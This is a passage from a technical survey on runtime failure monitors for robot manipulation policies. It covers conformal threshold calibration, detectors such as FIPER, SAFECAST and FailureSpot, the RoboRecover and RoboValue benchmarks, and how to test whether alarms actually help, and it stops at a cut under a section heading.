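The last moment at which a retreat or another try can still help depends on which response the robot uses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the simulator to saved points throughout each failed attempt and ran it forward several times from each one. Of 66 failures on a benchmark with altered scenes, only 14 contained any point from which the policy, left alone, would succeed at least half the time. With a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go of what it holds and backs off, 33 contained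 such a point. The median position of the last such point was step 44 without the recovery and step 64 with it.

Many alarms came later than that, including those of the monitor that typically took until step 133. When the robot dropped an object, the last good moment for it to carry on alone typically came 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor that waits for a visible accident would be too late. However, an alarm at a random time would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, so lateness alone doesn't prove that a monitor is badly designed.

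The chance of recovery doesn't always decline steadily. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 20 failures more closely, and in 8 of them the chance of recovery with the scripted recovery fell and then rose again. An arm pressing on an object may be in a worse position to retreat than the same arm half a second later. The halving search that Shangguan and colleagues used would be unreliable in such cases, because it depends on every stop before the last useful one also working.

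Waiting until an attempt ends does the least harm when someone can reset the whole scene and there is time for another attempt. Sheng and colleagues calculate from their second runs that detecting failure only at the end of the hammer task and then starting again would gain about 19.9 points, more than their corrections gained during the attempt. This would require a reliable way to recognise failure and put the objects back, and it would not undo damage such as a broken glass.

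### When a correct alarm is a mistake

Because failure-detection scores depend on how the attempt ended, an alarm on a recoverable error can look right.

Suppose the cube has slipped and is lying in the same spot at reading 39 in 100 attempts. Left alone, the policy picks it up and finishes in 70 of them. A retreat would give a 60% chance of success, so interrupting all 100 would mean ten fewer successes on average. Yet in each of the 30 failed recordings, the alarm counts as correct because a failure followed it, so the share of failures caught is 100%. The 70 false alarms raise the false alarm rate, but that rate can still be low if there are many other successful attempts without a slip.

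An attempt can also fail for a reason unrelated to the mistake that triggered the alarm. For example, the policy might drop the cube, pick it up again, and later fail to let go of it. An alarm at the drop still counts as a caught failure, even though the policy recovered from the drop.

Sheng and colleagues found many such cases when they collected examples for their learned correction. A planner with full knowledge of the simulated scene took over after alarms and completed 175 rescues. The team then replayed each case from the moment of the alarm, letting the policy continue without help. They rejected 88 of the rescues as unnecessary because the policy recovered often enough by itself.

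The effect of an alarm depends on the response it triggers, so a false alarm can be harmless and a correct one can be harmful. With its best settings, Backtrack raised an alarm in 33.7% of π0-FAST's attempts on LIBERO-Long, although only 14.7% fail without help, so it must have interrupted at least 22% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The success rate still rose by 7.1 points, which means Backtrack can't have ruined more than about 9% of those attempts. Raising the threshold to 0.995 cut the alarms to 19.6% of attempts and the gain to 4.1 points.

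*MOON* (2026), a study of simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings, makes the same calculation for attempts that set off an alarm. On one benchmark, its recovery method rescued 43.7% of the failing attempts it interrupted, but caused 44.7% of the ones that would have succeeded to fail. At those rates, rescues and losses are equal when 49.4% of the interrupted attempts would have succeeded if left alone. The actual share was 28.8%, so acting on the alarms rescued more attempts than it ruined, even though an interruption was slightly more likely to ruin a good attempt than to rescue a failing one.

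Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the two kinds of score directly. Their monitors passed in 61 of 75 cases when judged on five measures of detection and timing, but in none of 15 when judged on whether stopping and resetting on the alarms was better than never intervening. Part of the gap is due to the recordings, in which every failure ran to the time limit. *SAFE* removed the same bias by shortening its recordings.

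## Setting the threshold from recorded attempts

Once a team knows what share of good attempts it can afford to interrupt, it can find the threshold from recordings. That share is the permitted false-alarm rate, α, and the costs in the previous section determine it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the policy, the critic and the rule that combines the readings, including settings such as the window length.
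2. Record new attempts with the alarm switched off, in the conditions where the robot will work. These attempts form the calibration set, so nobody may use them for training.
3. Note the highest running score in each successful attempt.
4. Sort these maxima and choose one near the top as the threshold, so that about a share α of the successes would have gone above it.

The alarm stays off so that every attempt runs to its natural end. The cube-stacking policy succeeds 60% of the time, so about 82 attempts yield 49 successes.

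### Why a limit on each reading fails

If the threshold is set so that only 1% of all pooled healthy readings exceed it, the monitor can interrupt far more than 1% of good attempts, because one high reading is enough to interrupt an attempt. Over 100 independent readings, the chance of no alarm is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the monitor would interrupt 63% of good attempts. To interrupt only 10% of them, the threshold would have to be high enough that only about 0.1% of healthy readings exceed it.

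Wrong readings tend to come in runs, so the true figure is probably lower than 63%, but we can't tell from the 1% how much lower. Using the maxima avoids this problem because each maximum is taken over a complete attempt, including any runs of wrong readings.

### Choosing among the maxima

Suppose the team has recorded 49 successes and the robot begins another attempt that would succeed if left alone. If nothing distinguishes the new attempt from the recorded ones, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the sorted list. With the threshold set at the 45th smallest recorded maximum, the monitor raises a false alarm only if the new maximum takes one of the top five places, which has a 5/50, or 10%, chance of happening.

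With n successes and the k-th smallest maximum as the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). It stays at or below α if

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the basic rule of conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets limits by ranking a new case among recorded ones. The rule doesn't depend on the shape of the score's distribution or on how well the critic works.

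With eight successes and α at 10%, k is ⌈8.1⌉, or 9, but there are only eight maxima. Even the highest would be too low a threshold, because a new success would exceed it one time in nine, or about 11% of the time. No finite threshold qualifies, so the team has to record more attempts or accept a higher α.

| Successes recorded | Threshold for α = 10% | Average false-alarm rate | Threshold for α = 5% | Average false-alarm rate |
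|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | – | None | – |
| 9 | 9th smallest | 10% | None | – |
| 20 | 19th smallest | 9.5% | 20th smallest | 4.8% |
| 49 | 45th smallest | 10% | 48th smallest | 4% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 9.9% | 96th smallest | 5.0% |

*The Importance of Being a Band* (Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, 2021) gives the exact rate when no two scores tie as ⌊(n + 1)α⌋/(n + 1). This is always less than 1/(n + 1) below α, so rounding lowers the rate only slightly when the calibration set is large.

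The derivation assumes exchangeability, which means every order of the recorded and new attempts is equally likely. Independent attempts under the same conditions meet this assumption. The readings within an attempt can depend on each other in any way, which the CUSUM proofs don't allow.

### An average over calibration sets

The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have recorded, and the team has only one. If the 49 successes in that set went unusually smoothly, their maxima will be low, and the resulting threshold will interrupt more than 10% of later successes.

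If the attempts are independent, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. With the 45th of 49 maxima as the threshold, the true false-alarm rate has about a 12% chance of being above 15% and about a 10% chance of being below 5%. A team that wants more certainty can choose a higher maximum, such as the 48th, and be about 96% confident that the true rate is no more than 10%, but the monitor will miss more failures.

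The rate is also an average over attempts. If a team pools equal numbers of successful attempts from five tasks, a threshold that interrupts 2.5% of them at each of four tasks and 40% at the fifth has an overall rate of 10%. A team that needs the limit to hold for every task has to calibrate a separate threshold for each one, with enough successful attempts at each.

### Thresholds that change during an attempt

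The score often follows a pattern during healthy attempts. In the cube example, suppose it averages 0.1 for most of the attempt but 0.5 around reading 40, when the gripper hides the cube. A constant threshold must be above this normal peak, perhaps at 0.7. The monitor will then miss a slip at reading 60 that raises the score to 0.5.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, argue for a threshold that follows the pattern. Their system, FAIL-Detect, learns from successful attempts only and raises an alarm when its score leaves a band around the normal course. The band comes from functional conformal prediction, which treats each attempt's whole series of scores as one object. It takes four steps:

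1. Split the recorded successes into two groups.
2. Use the first group to find the average score μ(t) at each reading, and choose a scale s(t) for the normal variation there.
3. For each success in the second group, find its largest deviation from the average at any reading, measured in units of s(t).
4. Apply the rank rule to these deviations to get a multiplier q, and set the threshold at μ(t) + q · s(t).

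Suppose s is 0.1 around the grasp and 0.05 elsewhere, and q comes out at 2. The threshold is then 0.7 at reading 40 and 0.2 at reading 60, and the monitor detects the slip. The false-alarm guarantee still covers the whole attempt, because step 3 reduces each attempt to one number.

A band works better than a constant threshold only if successful attempts reach each stage at similar times. Suppose the policy sometimes misses its first grasp and succeeds at reading 60, where the score reaches its usual peak of 0.5. That is a deviation of 8 units. If more than a share α of the recorded successes look like this, q will probably be about 8, and the threshold will rise to 0.5 at most readings and 1.3 around the first grasp. A constant threshold of 0.7 would then be more sensitive than the band at reading 40, where mistakes are likely.

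Splitting the recordings also reduces the number available for the rank rule. When 25 of 49 successes go into the second group, the lowest possible α is 1/26, or 3.8%, compared with 2% for a constant threshold. The band also has no reliable values for the later readings of an attempt that runs longer than the recorded ones.

### FIPER

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) compares these choices in a monitor called FIPER, which raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy is also uncertain which action to take. Either sign alone can be harmless, since a policy may handle a new scene well, and it may be uncertain because its demonstrations include several ways to do the same thing.

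#### Two scores

The first score uses two neural networks to measure how unfamiliar a scene is. Both receive the policy's internal summary of the camera images and robot state. One network has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's output on data from the robot's successful attempts. The score is the distance between their outputs, which is small on familiar scenes and tends to be larger on unfamiliar ones.

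The second score, action-chunk entropy, measures how scattered the policy's plans are. The policy generates 30 to 256 action chunks from the same observation, depending on the task. For each future step, the program divides the space of gripper positions into cells and finds the share p of the samples in each cell. The entropy for that step is the sum of −p · log₂ p over the cells, and the score is the sum of the entropies for all steps in the chunk.

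Suppose the policy generates 32 plans for passing an obstacle, half to the left and half to the right. At a given step, the plans fall into two cells and the entropy is 1 bit. If all 32 fall into different cells, the entropy is 5 bits. The variance could be large in both cases, although the plans follow two clear routes in the first case and none in the second.

FIPER sums each score over a sliding window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same reading. In the best-performing version, the windows cover 25 and 50 readings. Attempts at one task, pushing a chair under a table, last at most 22 readings, so both sums are running totals for that task.

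#### Three kinds of threshold

Römer and colleagues tried a constant threshold based on the maximum score in each trajectory, a conformal band, and a limit set separately at each reading. They describe the third as a quantile in one place and as an average plus a multiple of the standard deviation in another. Only the constant threshold and the band carry the false-alarm guarantee. With separate limits, the chance of a false alarm accumulates across readings, as it did when 1% per reading became 63% per attempt.

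If each score alone would interrupt at most 10% of successful attempts, interrupting only when both are high also stays within 10%. If either score can trigger an interruption, the limit rises to 20%, so a team that wants 10% can calibrate each score at 5%.

The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, with diffusion and flow-matching policies instead of large VLAs. The team calibrated with 50 successful attempts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The results are averages over the five tasks and over permitted false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. Alarm time is measured as a fraction of the longest allowed attempt, using only the failures caught.

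| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Both scores | Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Both scores | Separate limits | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Either score | Conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
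| Either score | Separate limits | 100% | 95% | 0.53 | 0.02 |

When both scores are required, the band and the separate limits are equally accurate but suit different robots. At these rates, in 100 attempts at cube stacking with 40 failures, the band would catch 29 failures and raise 10 false alarms, while the separate limits would catch 36 and raise 21. The separate limits also raise the alarm much earlier, so a retreat would have more time to work.

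Römer and colleagues prefer the separate limits because they judge monitors by time-weighted accuracy, which ReAP's tests also used. On this measure, FIPER scores 0.65 with separate limits and 0.62 with the band. The best earlier method they tested, the score from FAIL-Detect, reaches 0.60. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team chose each method's window and threshold type based on its results on the same five tasks.

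The best kind of threshold depends on the score. Of the seven methods compared, four did best with the constant threshold and three with the separate limits.

#### Why the false alarms exceeded the limit

The permitted false-alarm rates average 5.5%, but the band produced 16% and the constant threshold 13%. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, which assumes that calibration and test attempts share the same conditions. All the calibration attempts took place in ordinary conditions, but the team changed the scene in about 71% of the test attempts, for example by altering the size of the blocks. On the two real tasks, all 40 test attempts used changed scenes.

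Römer and colleagues also calibrated the threshold on the same successful attempts they had used to train the first score. A network usually gives lower scores to attempts it trained on than to new ones, so the resulting threshold is too low. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee requires separate recordings, but say that using the same ones for training and calibration worked well in practice.

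The calibration sets were also small. With 10 successes, the rank rule gives a finite constant threshold when α is 10%, but not at the nine lower rates the team tested. Any finite threshold at those rates lacks the guarantee.

### Missed failures

Calibrating on successes limits false alarms but not missed failures. If a monitor ignored the cameras and drew a random number at each reading, the rank rule would still find a threshold that interrupts 10% of good attempts, and this guarantee would be as valid as an excellent critic's. The monitor would stop only about 10% of failing attempts of the same length.

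Measuring how many failures a threshold catches requires testing it on recorded failures. The 82 cube-stacking attempts that gave 49 successes also gave about 33 failures, so collecting this data may require no extra attempts. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time would give only two or three failures alongside 49 successes, which is far too few. Even with 40 failures, if the threshold catches 30, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 60% to 86%.

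The same ranking argument, applied to labelled failures, can also limit misses. Suppose the team has 39 recorded failures and wants to miss at most 20% of new ones. It sorts the failures by their highest running scores and uses the eighth smallest as the threshold. A new failure is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking, so the chance that its highest score falls below the threshold is 8/40, or 20%.

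The successes set a lower limit on the threshold, and the failures set an upper limit. If the lower limit is 0.7 and the upper limit, the eighth smallest failure maximum, is 0.9, any threshold between them meets both goals. If the upper limit is 0.5, no threshold does, and the team has to accept more errors of one kind or improve the score. The maximum for each failure should come only from readings early enough for the response to help.

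The limit on misses is the more fragile of the two because it depends on future failures resembling recorded ones. Xu and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every way a policy might fail. In one simple task, putting a square piece on a peg, a single policy dropped the piece early, dropped it late, left it tilted on the peg in several ways, or never picked it up.

*SAFE* also sets its band from successful attempts alone, so its guarantee applies only to false alarms, even though its score was trained partly on labelled failures.

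### What breaks the guarantee

A new task or scene can change how high the score goes in a healthy attempt. *SAFE* tested this directly by calibrating the band on familiar tasks and using it on tasks that were new to the monitor. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the permitted level in two of five tests and exceeded it in the other three, including the one on a real arm.

Updating the policy can also make the threshold unreliable, even if the room hasn't changed. The robot may move faster or hesitate at different points, and if the monitor reads the policy's internal features, retraining can change what those features mean. The team has to record new attempts and recalibrate the threshold, even if the new policy is better.

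The guarantee covers an attempt only up to its first alarm. Suppose a false alarm sends the arm back at reading 39. The attempt now differs from every recording in the calibration set, because none of them contained a retreat. The cube may have moved, and a band will compare the second approach to it with the later stages of a normal attempt. Attempts that reach this point are also a biased sample, since all had unusually high scores. A second alarm needs its own threshold, based on recordings of how attempts continue after a retreat.

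A team can also set the threshold too low by recalibrating on attempts recorded while the alarm was active. The alarm has already interrupted the would-be successes with the highest scores, so the remaining successes all peak below the current threshold. If the team again chooses a value that 10% of these peaks exceed, the new threshold interrupts about 19% of all attempts that would otherwise succeed, and a third round raises this to 27%. Letting a random sample of attempts run without the alarm avoids the problem, provided the robot can do so safely.

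### Calibrating for changed scenes

If the robot will work in changing conditions, the team can include such changes in its recordings. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAFECAST*, which extends *SAFE*. They added distracting objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the VLA again, and recorded what happened. For example, they changed "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl".

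The new recordings can help train the score, set the threshold, or both. For training in simulation, the team rejected attempts in which the arm's path nearly repeated an earlier one. They then tested each version under stronger changes. On the real Franka arm, these included new objects, new tasks, different lighting and unusual starting positions. The table gives the F1 for detecting failures, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

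| Test | Always predict failure | SAFE | Changed scenes in training | Changed scenes in calibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The full method beat SAFE in every test. But with π0 on the real arm, its F1 was 0.54, well below the 0.73 that a monitor would get by stopping every attempt. Stopping every attempt gives a high F1 when most attempts fail, as in the Robometer test, but a score as low as 0.54 still means that the monitor missed many failures.

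Averages up to a permitted rate of 90% also say little about a practical threshold. At 10%, the scores on the real arm were as follows:

| Policy | SAFE | Changed scenes in training | Changed scenes in calibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| π0-FAST | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

At this setting, changing only the calibration set made almost no difference, and combining that change with the improved training made the results worse. A likely reason is that successes in cluttered scenes have higher scores. Including them in the calibration set raises the threshold, so the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures. F1 doesn't count the successful attempts that the monitor correctly lets continue, so reducing false alarms improves it only a little.

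Rajaprakash and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of failures caught against false alarms. The full method raised it from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real arm and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. These values can't be compared with the AUROCs in earlier sections, because the area appears to include only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reach. A detector that always predicts failure scores 0 on this measure, whereas its AUROC would be 0.5. After correction for 12 comparisons, the full method's gain was statistically significant in three of the four tests, but not for OpenVLA.

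The monitor generally did worse with a wider pool of changes, including lighting and table texture, than with only distracting objects and reworded instructions. Combining those two raised OpenVLA's best F1 to 0.959, from 0.922 with visual changes only. For π0, the combination also had the best F1, but the area under the curve fell from 0.47 to 0.28.

Simulated recordings can replace some of the real ones. A score trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on recordings of the real arm in changed scenes had an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 when training and calibration both used a smaller set of real recordings.

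Rajaprakash and colleagues don't claim to restore the conformal guarantee. A threshold set from recordings of both ordinary and changed scenes would keep its guaranteed false-alarm rate if the robot later encountered the two in the same proportions. A team can choose how many cluttered tables to include in its calibration set, but it usually can't know how many the robot will encounter.

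## Testing the monitor and finding where it fails

A calibrated threshold limits how often a monitor interrupts good attempts, but it doesn't show whether the interruptions help. The easiest test is to rank recorded attempts by their scores. A harder one is to compare the time of each alarm with the moment the error began. The hardest is to run the same attempts with the monitor on and off, and only this test measures what happens when the monitor acts.

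### Ranking recorded attempts

Ranking recorded attempts by score is a quick way to reject a bad score, because it requires only recordings with known outcomes. If the AUROC on new tasks is close to 0.5, the score contains very little information about which attempts fail, and a better threshold won't help much. A high AUROC is harder to interpret, because the score may track something that is only correlated with failure.

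Elapsed time is the usual confound, so *SAFE* cut its recordings to equal length. In their survey, Liang and colleagues included a clock as a baseline. They measured how closely each model's score rises with time on successful attempts, a common test of progress models. The clock scored a perfect 1.000, higher than every model, although it can't detect setbacks. Another baseline always predicts that the task is advancing. About nine in ten changes in their videos were advances, so this baseline outscored half of the specialised single-camera models on a measure that gives advances and setbacks equal weight.

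A critic should therefore beat a clock on recordings of equal length. Once it controls a robot, it should also beat the same response on a fixed schedule, as ACRO did. Monitors without a value model are a further baseline, and three of them are common in recent comparisons:

- **Sentinel**, which Agia and colleagues published in 2024, covers both kinds of failure that Agia separates. One part, STAC, samples several action chunks and measures how much successive plans disagree where they overlap, which catches erratic motion. The other part asks a vision-language model whether the robot will finish in time, which catches a lack of progress.
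- **FAIL-Detect**, from the previous section, uses a score called LogpZO. It measures how far the policy's internal summary of the scene lies from the summaries in successful attempts.
- **ActProbe** needs only one action chunk per decision. A small trained network converts the chunk's size and its agreement with the previous chunk into a failure score.

The agreement between chunks is easy to calculate. Suppose each chunk has H actions and the robot executes the first K. Action K + 1 of the old plan and action 1 of the new plan then refer to the same moment, so the disagreement is the average distance between such pairs:

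c_t = (1/M) · Σ ‖a_(t−1)^(K+j) − a_t^j‖, for j = 1 to M

M is the number of pairs compared, the smaller of K and H − K. In the cube example, H is 16 and K is 4, so M is 4. If the old plan moves the gripper 1 cm left at each of the next four steps and the new plan moves it 1 cm right, c is 2 cm. If the arm hovers over the blue cube with the same plan every time, c is zero, so a monitor that used only c would miss the hovering.

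*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested these scores and its own detector on the same recordings of 500 LIBERO-10 attempts by each of three policies. The monitors that need training were trained on three of the ten tasks. The table gives AUROC on the other seven, first for ranking whole attempts and then for ranking individual steps.

| Monitor | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, one sample | 0.642 / 0.642 | 0.733 / 0.839 | – |
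| LogpZO | 0.673 / 0.698 | 0.811 / 0.745 | 0.548 / 0.634 |
| ActProbe | 0.695 / 0.554 | – | 0.585 / 0.646 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.677 / 0.766 | 0.695 / 0.819 | 0.545 / 0.647 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.632 / 0.700 | 0.734 / 0.652 | 0.572 / 0.677 |
| FailureSpot-MLP | 0.818 / 0.905 | 0.826 / 0.858 | 0.503 / 0.630 |
| FailureSpot-LSTM | 0.786 / 0.843 | 0.783 / 0.844 | 0.561 / 0.665 |

The STAC row shows results for a lower-compute version that compares single plans and leaves out Sentinel's vision-language model, so the full system might do better. SAFE's scores are mostly lower than in its original tests, probably because it was trained on three tasks here instead of seven.

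On π0, ActProbe ranks whole attempts slightly better than SAFE-MLP, but its ranking of individual steps is close to chance. A team that looked only at whole attempts could choose ActProbe and get alarms at nearly random moments. On OpenVLA, no monitor in the table is much use for new tasks. One version of FailureSpot's monitor ranks whole attempts at chance level.

### Comparing alarms with the start of the error

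Ranking individual steps requires knowing when each attempt went wrong. Ma and colleagues reviewed the recordings frame by frame and marked the first clear departure from the task, such as a missed object, a frozen arm or aimless movement. If the robot recovered and finished, they also marked the recovery, so a slip followed by a good grasp counts as bad only between the two marks. This separates recoverable errors from fatal ones better than labeling every step with the attempt's final outcome.

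Such marks let an engineer sort the alarms. Suppose the red cube slips at reading 38 in 40 failed attempts, and a retreat can still help until reading 60. These counts are made up:

| First alarm | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Before reading 38 | 8 |
| Readings 38 to 60 | 18 |
| After reading 60 | 6 |
| Never | 8 |

By the usual score, the monitor caught 32 of the 40 failures, or 80%. But the alarm came after the slip and in time to help in only 18 of the 40, or 45%. The eight alarms that came before the slip might be real predictions or false alarms in attempts that went wrong later. If the monitor raises early alarms just as often in successful attempts, they are probably false.

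Ma and colleagues report timing more coarsely, by comparing the average alarm time with the average start of the error. At the most accurate setting, the average alarm came before the average start, which they take as a sign that the robot would have time to respond. But averages can hide large timing mistakes, since an alarm 20 readings early in one attempt and one 20 readings late in another average out to zero.

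The start of an error also depends on how it is defined. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) mark it automatically as either the last time the robot drops the object or a deadline, whichever comes first. The deadline is the step by which a chosen share of successful attempts had reached the stage that the failed attempt never reaches. This means people spend much less time watching attempts to mark errors, but an arm that misses its grasp at reading 38 might not pass the deadline until reading 55. An alarm at reading 40 would then count as early, even though it came after the missed grasp. Rates of early alarms from two papers are comparable only if both define the start the same way.

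#### Reducing the labelling

Labeling 1,500 recordings by hand is slow, so FailureSpot's training uses hand labels for fewer than 25 attempts per policy. The detector first trains on automatic labels based on the size and consistency of the planned actions. The team then hand-labels only the attempts where the detector's predictions are least certain, measured by the entropy of its failure probability.

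On new tasks, the π0 detector trained only on automatic labels ranked steps with an AUROC of 0.307, well below chance. Marking randomly chosen attempts raised this to 0.783, and marking the most uncertain ones raised it to 0.905. A likely reason for the low initial score is that π0 often fails by repeating the same useless grasp. Its plans then agree with each other, and agreement is automatically labelled as healthy.

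None of these alarms moved a robot, and Ma and colleagues leave intervention to later work.

### Running the same attempts with and without the monitor

In a paired trial, the team runs each starting scene at least twice, once with the monitor off and once with it on. A second run with the monitor off measures how often the outcome changes by chance, as Sheng and colleagues found. A run in which the robot retreats on a schedule shows whether the alarm adds anything beyond the retreat itself. Nobody can restore a scene exactly on a real robot, so it helps to alternate the conditions and have someone score the results without knowing which condition they are watching.

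If the monitor rescues r attempts and loses l out of N, the net gain is (r − l)/N, with

standard error ≈ √(r + l − (r − l)²/N) / N

Lee and colleagues counted 70 rescues and 26 losses in 600 pairs, a gain of 7.3 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 4.2 to 10.5. By the same formula, a team that expects a monitor to rescue 12 attempts and ruin 4 in every 100 needs about 190 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Twenty trials per task on a real arm can reveal only very large effects.

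Every movement has to count towards the time limit, including retreats. Suppose the limit is 400 steps, and the robot finishes after 380 steps of ordinary control and 90 steps of retreating. It has missed the deadline by 70 steps, but a test that leaves out the retreats would record a success.

#### Starting from the error in RoboRecover

A good policy rarely makes errors, so most attempts in ordinary trials need no help. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead starts each test from an error. Three annotators watched each recording and chose a moment after which the attempt had gone wrong and stayed wrong. For each test, a program replays the recorded actions up to that moment and then hands control to a policy, so every policy faces the same bad situation.

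The benchmark has 1,000 such situations in each of two simulators, LIBERO and RoboTwin, and reserves 200 from each simulator for testing. To exclude situations that were too easy or too hard, Li and colleagues kept only those in which four reference policies together succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 trials. They also checked that replays placed the gripper and objects within 2 mm of their original positions.

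With the VLA π0.5 in LIBERO, they compared several responses:

| Response | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 64.4% |
| Start 30 steps earlier | 74.0% |
| Go back 30 steps at the monitor's first alarm | 77.0% |
| Give a correction policy control for 30 steps | 71.2% |
| Give it control at the monitor's first alarm | 75.5% |

Most of the improvement in the third row comes from going back 30 steps, and the monitor's timing adds three points. Those three points could be chance, since the 95% interval for the first row alone runs from 59.2% to 69.5%. Going back means replaying a shorter recording, which puts the objects back where they were, something a real arm can't do. The replayed steps don't count toward the time limit, so the policy has the full limit from the moment it takes over.

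A larger gap in the benchmark is that every situation begins after an error, so it can't be used to measure how often a monitor would interrupt a healthy attempt. Li and colleagues built a similar monitor for RoboTwin that acts on a single bad frame. On held-out recordings, it wrongly marked about 13% of frames from before the error as bad. If those mistakes were independent, it would interrupt almost every healthy attempt of 100 frames. The same monitor recognised about 85% of bad frames in validation. But it raised no alarm in 48 of 200 tests with a policy called X-VLA, although every test began in a bad situation, so its mistakes apparently cluster in particular attempts.

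RoboRecover is more informative about policies. From normal starting positions in LIBERO, the policy UnifoLM succeeded 98.8% of the time and π0.5 94.2%. From the error situations, UnifoLM succeeded 48.0% of the time and π0.5 64.4%. A team can't tell from the ordinary success rate how well its policy will recover from errors.

In RoboTwin, policies recovered from 15% to 20% of their own errors, while the best alternative policy recovered from 58% to 70% of the same errors. Switching to a different policy may therefore work better than retrying with the same one. Part of the gap in recovery rates is due to how the team selected the errors. They took them from attempts that the original policy had failed and discarded any from which it had recovered.

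A full test of a monitor needs trials that start in error situations, to measure how many failures the monitor's response can rescue, and trials that start normally, to measure how many successes the response ruins.

### How value models respond to setbacks and retries

Many teams would rather use a ready-made reward or value model than train a critic for their own policy. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 35 two-armed tasks, 15 in simulation and 20 on real robots. Its recordings include matched sets that begin with the same error and then continue in three ways. In one example, the arm drops a red cube and then either carries on with an empty gripper, picks the cube up again, or tries to pick it up, misses, and carries on.

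A good score should fall when an error occurs and not rise until an attempt to fix it begins. It should rise during the attempt, then keep rising if the attempt succeeds or fall if it fails. Liu and colleagues measure the direction of a stretch of readings by adding up the changes from each reading to every later one and dividing by the sum of their absolute values. They give more weight to readings that represent more time. With three equally spaced scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.45, the changes are −0.10, −0.05 and +0.05. The result is −0.10/0.20, or −0.5, so the stretch counts as falling.

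The table gives the share of recordings in which each model's score moved the right way. Flora, RoboFAC and Robo-Dopamine are models for judging robots, and GPT-6.1 Sol is a general model from OpenAI. Robo-Dopamine also received one demonstration of each task.

| Model | Doesn't rise while the error remains | Rises after a successful fix | Falls after a failed fix | Every direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
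| Flora | 44% | 89% | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45% | 89% | 48% | 33% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B | 39% | 85% | 49% | 39% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 61% | 53% | 65% | 34% |

Coin flips would get every direction right in about 17% of recordings, so even the best models are not far ahead of chance. Three of the four models nearly always raise their scores after a successful fix, but they also do so after about half of the failed ones. Their scores rise in more than half of the recordings where the robot carries on without correcting an error, as when the arm moves to the blue cube with nothing in its gripper. A rule that looks for falling scores might detect the slip but then mark the attempt as fine when scores rise, even though the robot is achieving nothing.

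RoboFAC's score tends to make the opposite error. It falls more often after a failed fix but rises after only about half of the successful ones, so it would be more likely to interrupt a robot that had just corrected itself.

The models were also imprecise about when an error began. Among those that received no demonstration, Flora had the smallest average timing error, at 25% of the attempt's length, or 25 readings out of 100 in the cube example. A version of TOPReward built on a 32-billion-parameter model ordered the steps of successful attempts almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation fell to 0.25 when the team played recordings forward and then backward, a test on which a score that always rose would get 0.

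The survey by Liang and colleagues found similar problems in naturally occurring failures of real robots. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the whole shelf after 19.6 seconds. True progress drops to zero, but only five of nine models lowered their scores, and two ended with higher scores than before the fall.

Detection also depended on the kind of error. General-purpose models often detected when the robot dropped an object, but their scores barely changed when it put one in the wrong place. A model that doesn't compare the action with the instruction scores setting the red cube on the wrong block as progress. False alarms were just as troublesome, because the typical specialised model reported a setback at a quarter of the moments when the task was advancing.

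The balance between missed setbacks and false alarms depends on how an engineer presents the video. When GPT-6.1 Sol received the whole video in order, it found only 24% of the setbacks, but 74% of its reports were right. When it compared two frames at a time, it found 36% of the setbacks, but only 33% of its reports were right.

### Scores that respond to something other than the error

A critic can rank failures well simply because its scores depend on the task, the scene or the time. Suppose there are 50 recordings of each of two tasks, and the policy fails 80% of attempts at one and 20% at the other. A monitor that outputs only the name of the task has an AUROC of 0.80, although it uses no information about the robot's behaviour. Calculating the AUROC within each task exposes the problem, because the same monitor scores 0.5 on both.

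Task recognition would also explain some of the alarms that SAFE raised after a single timestep.

#### A linear readout under visual changes

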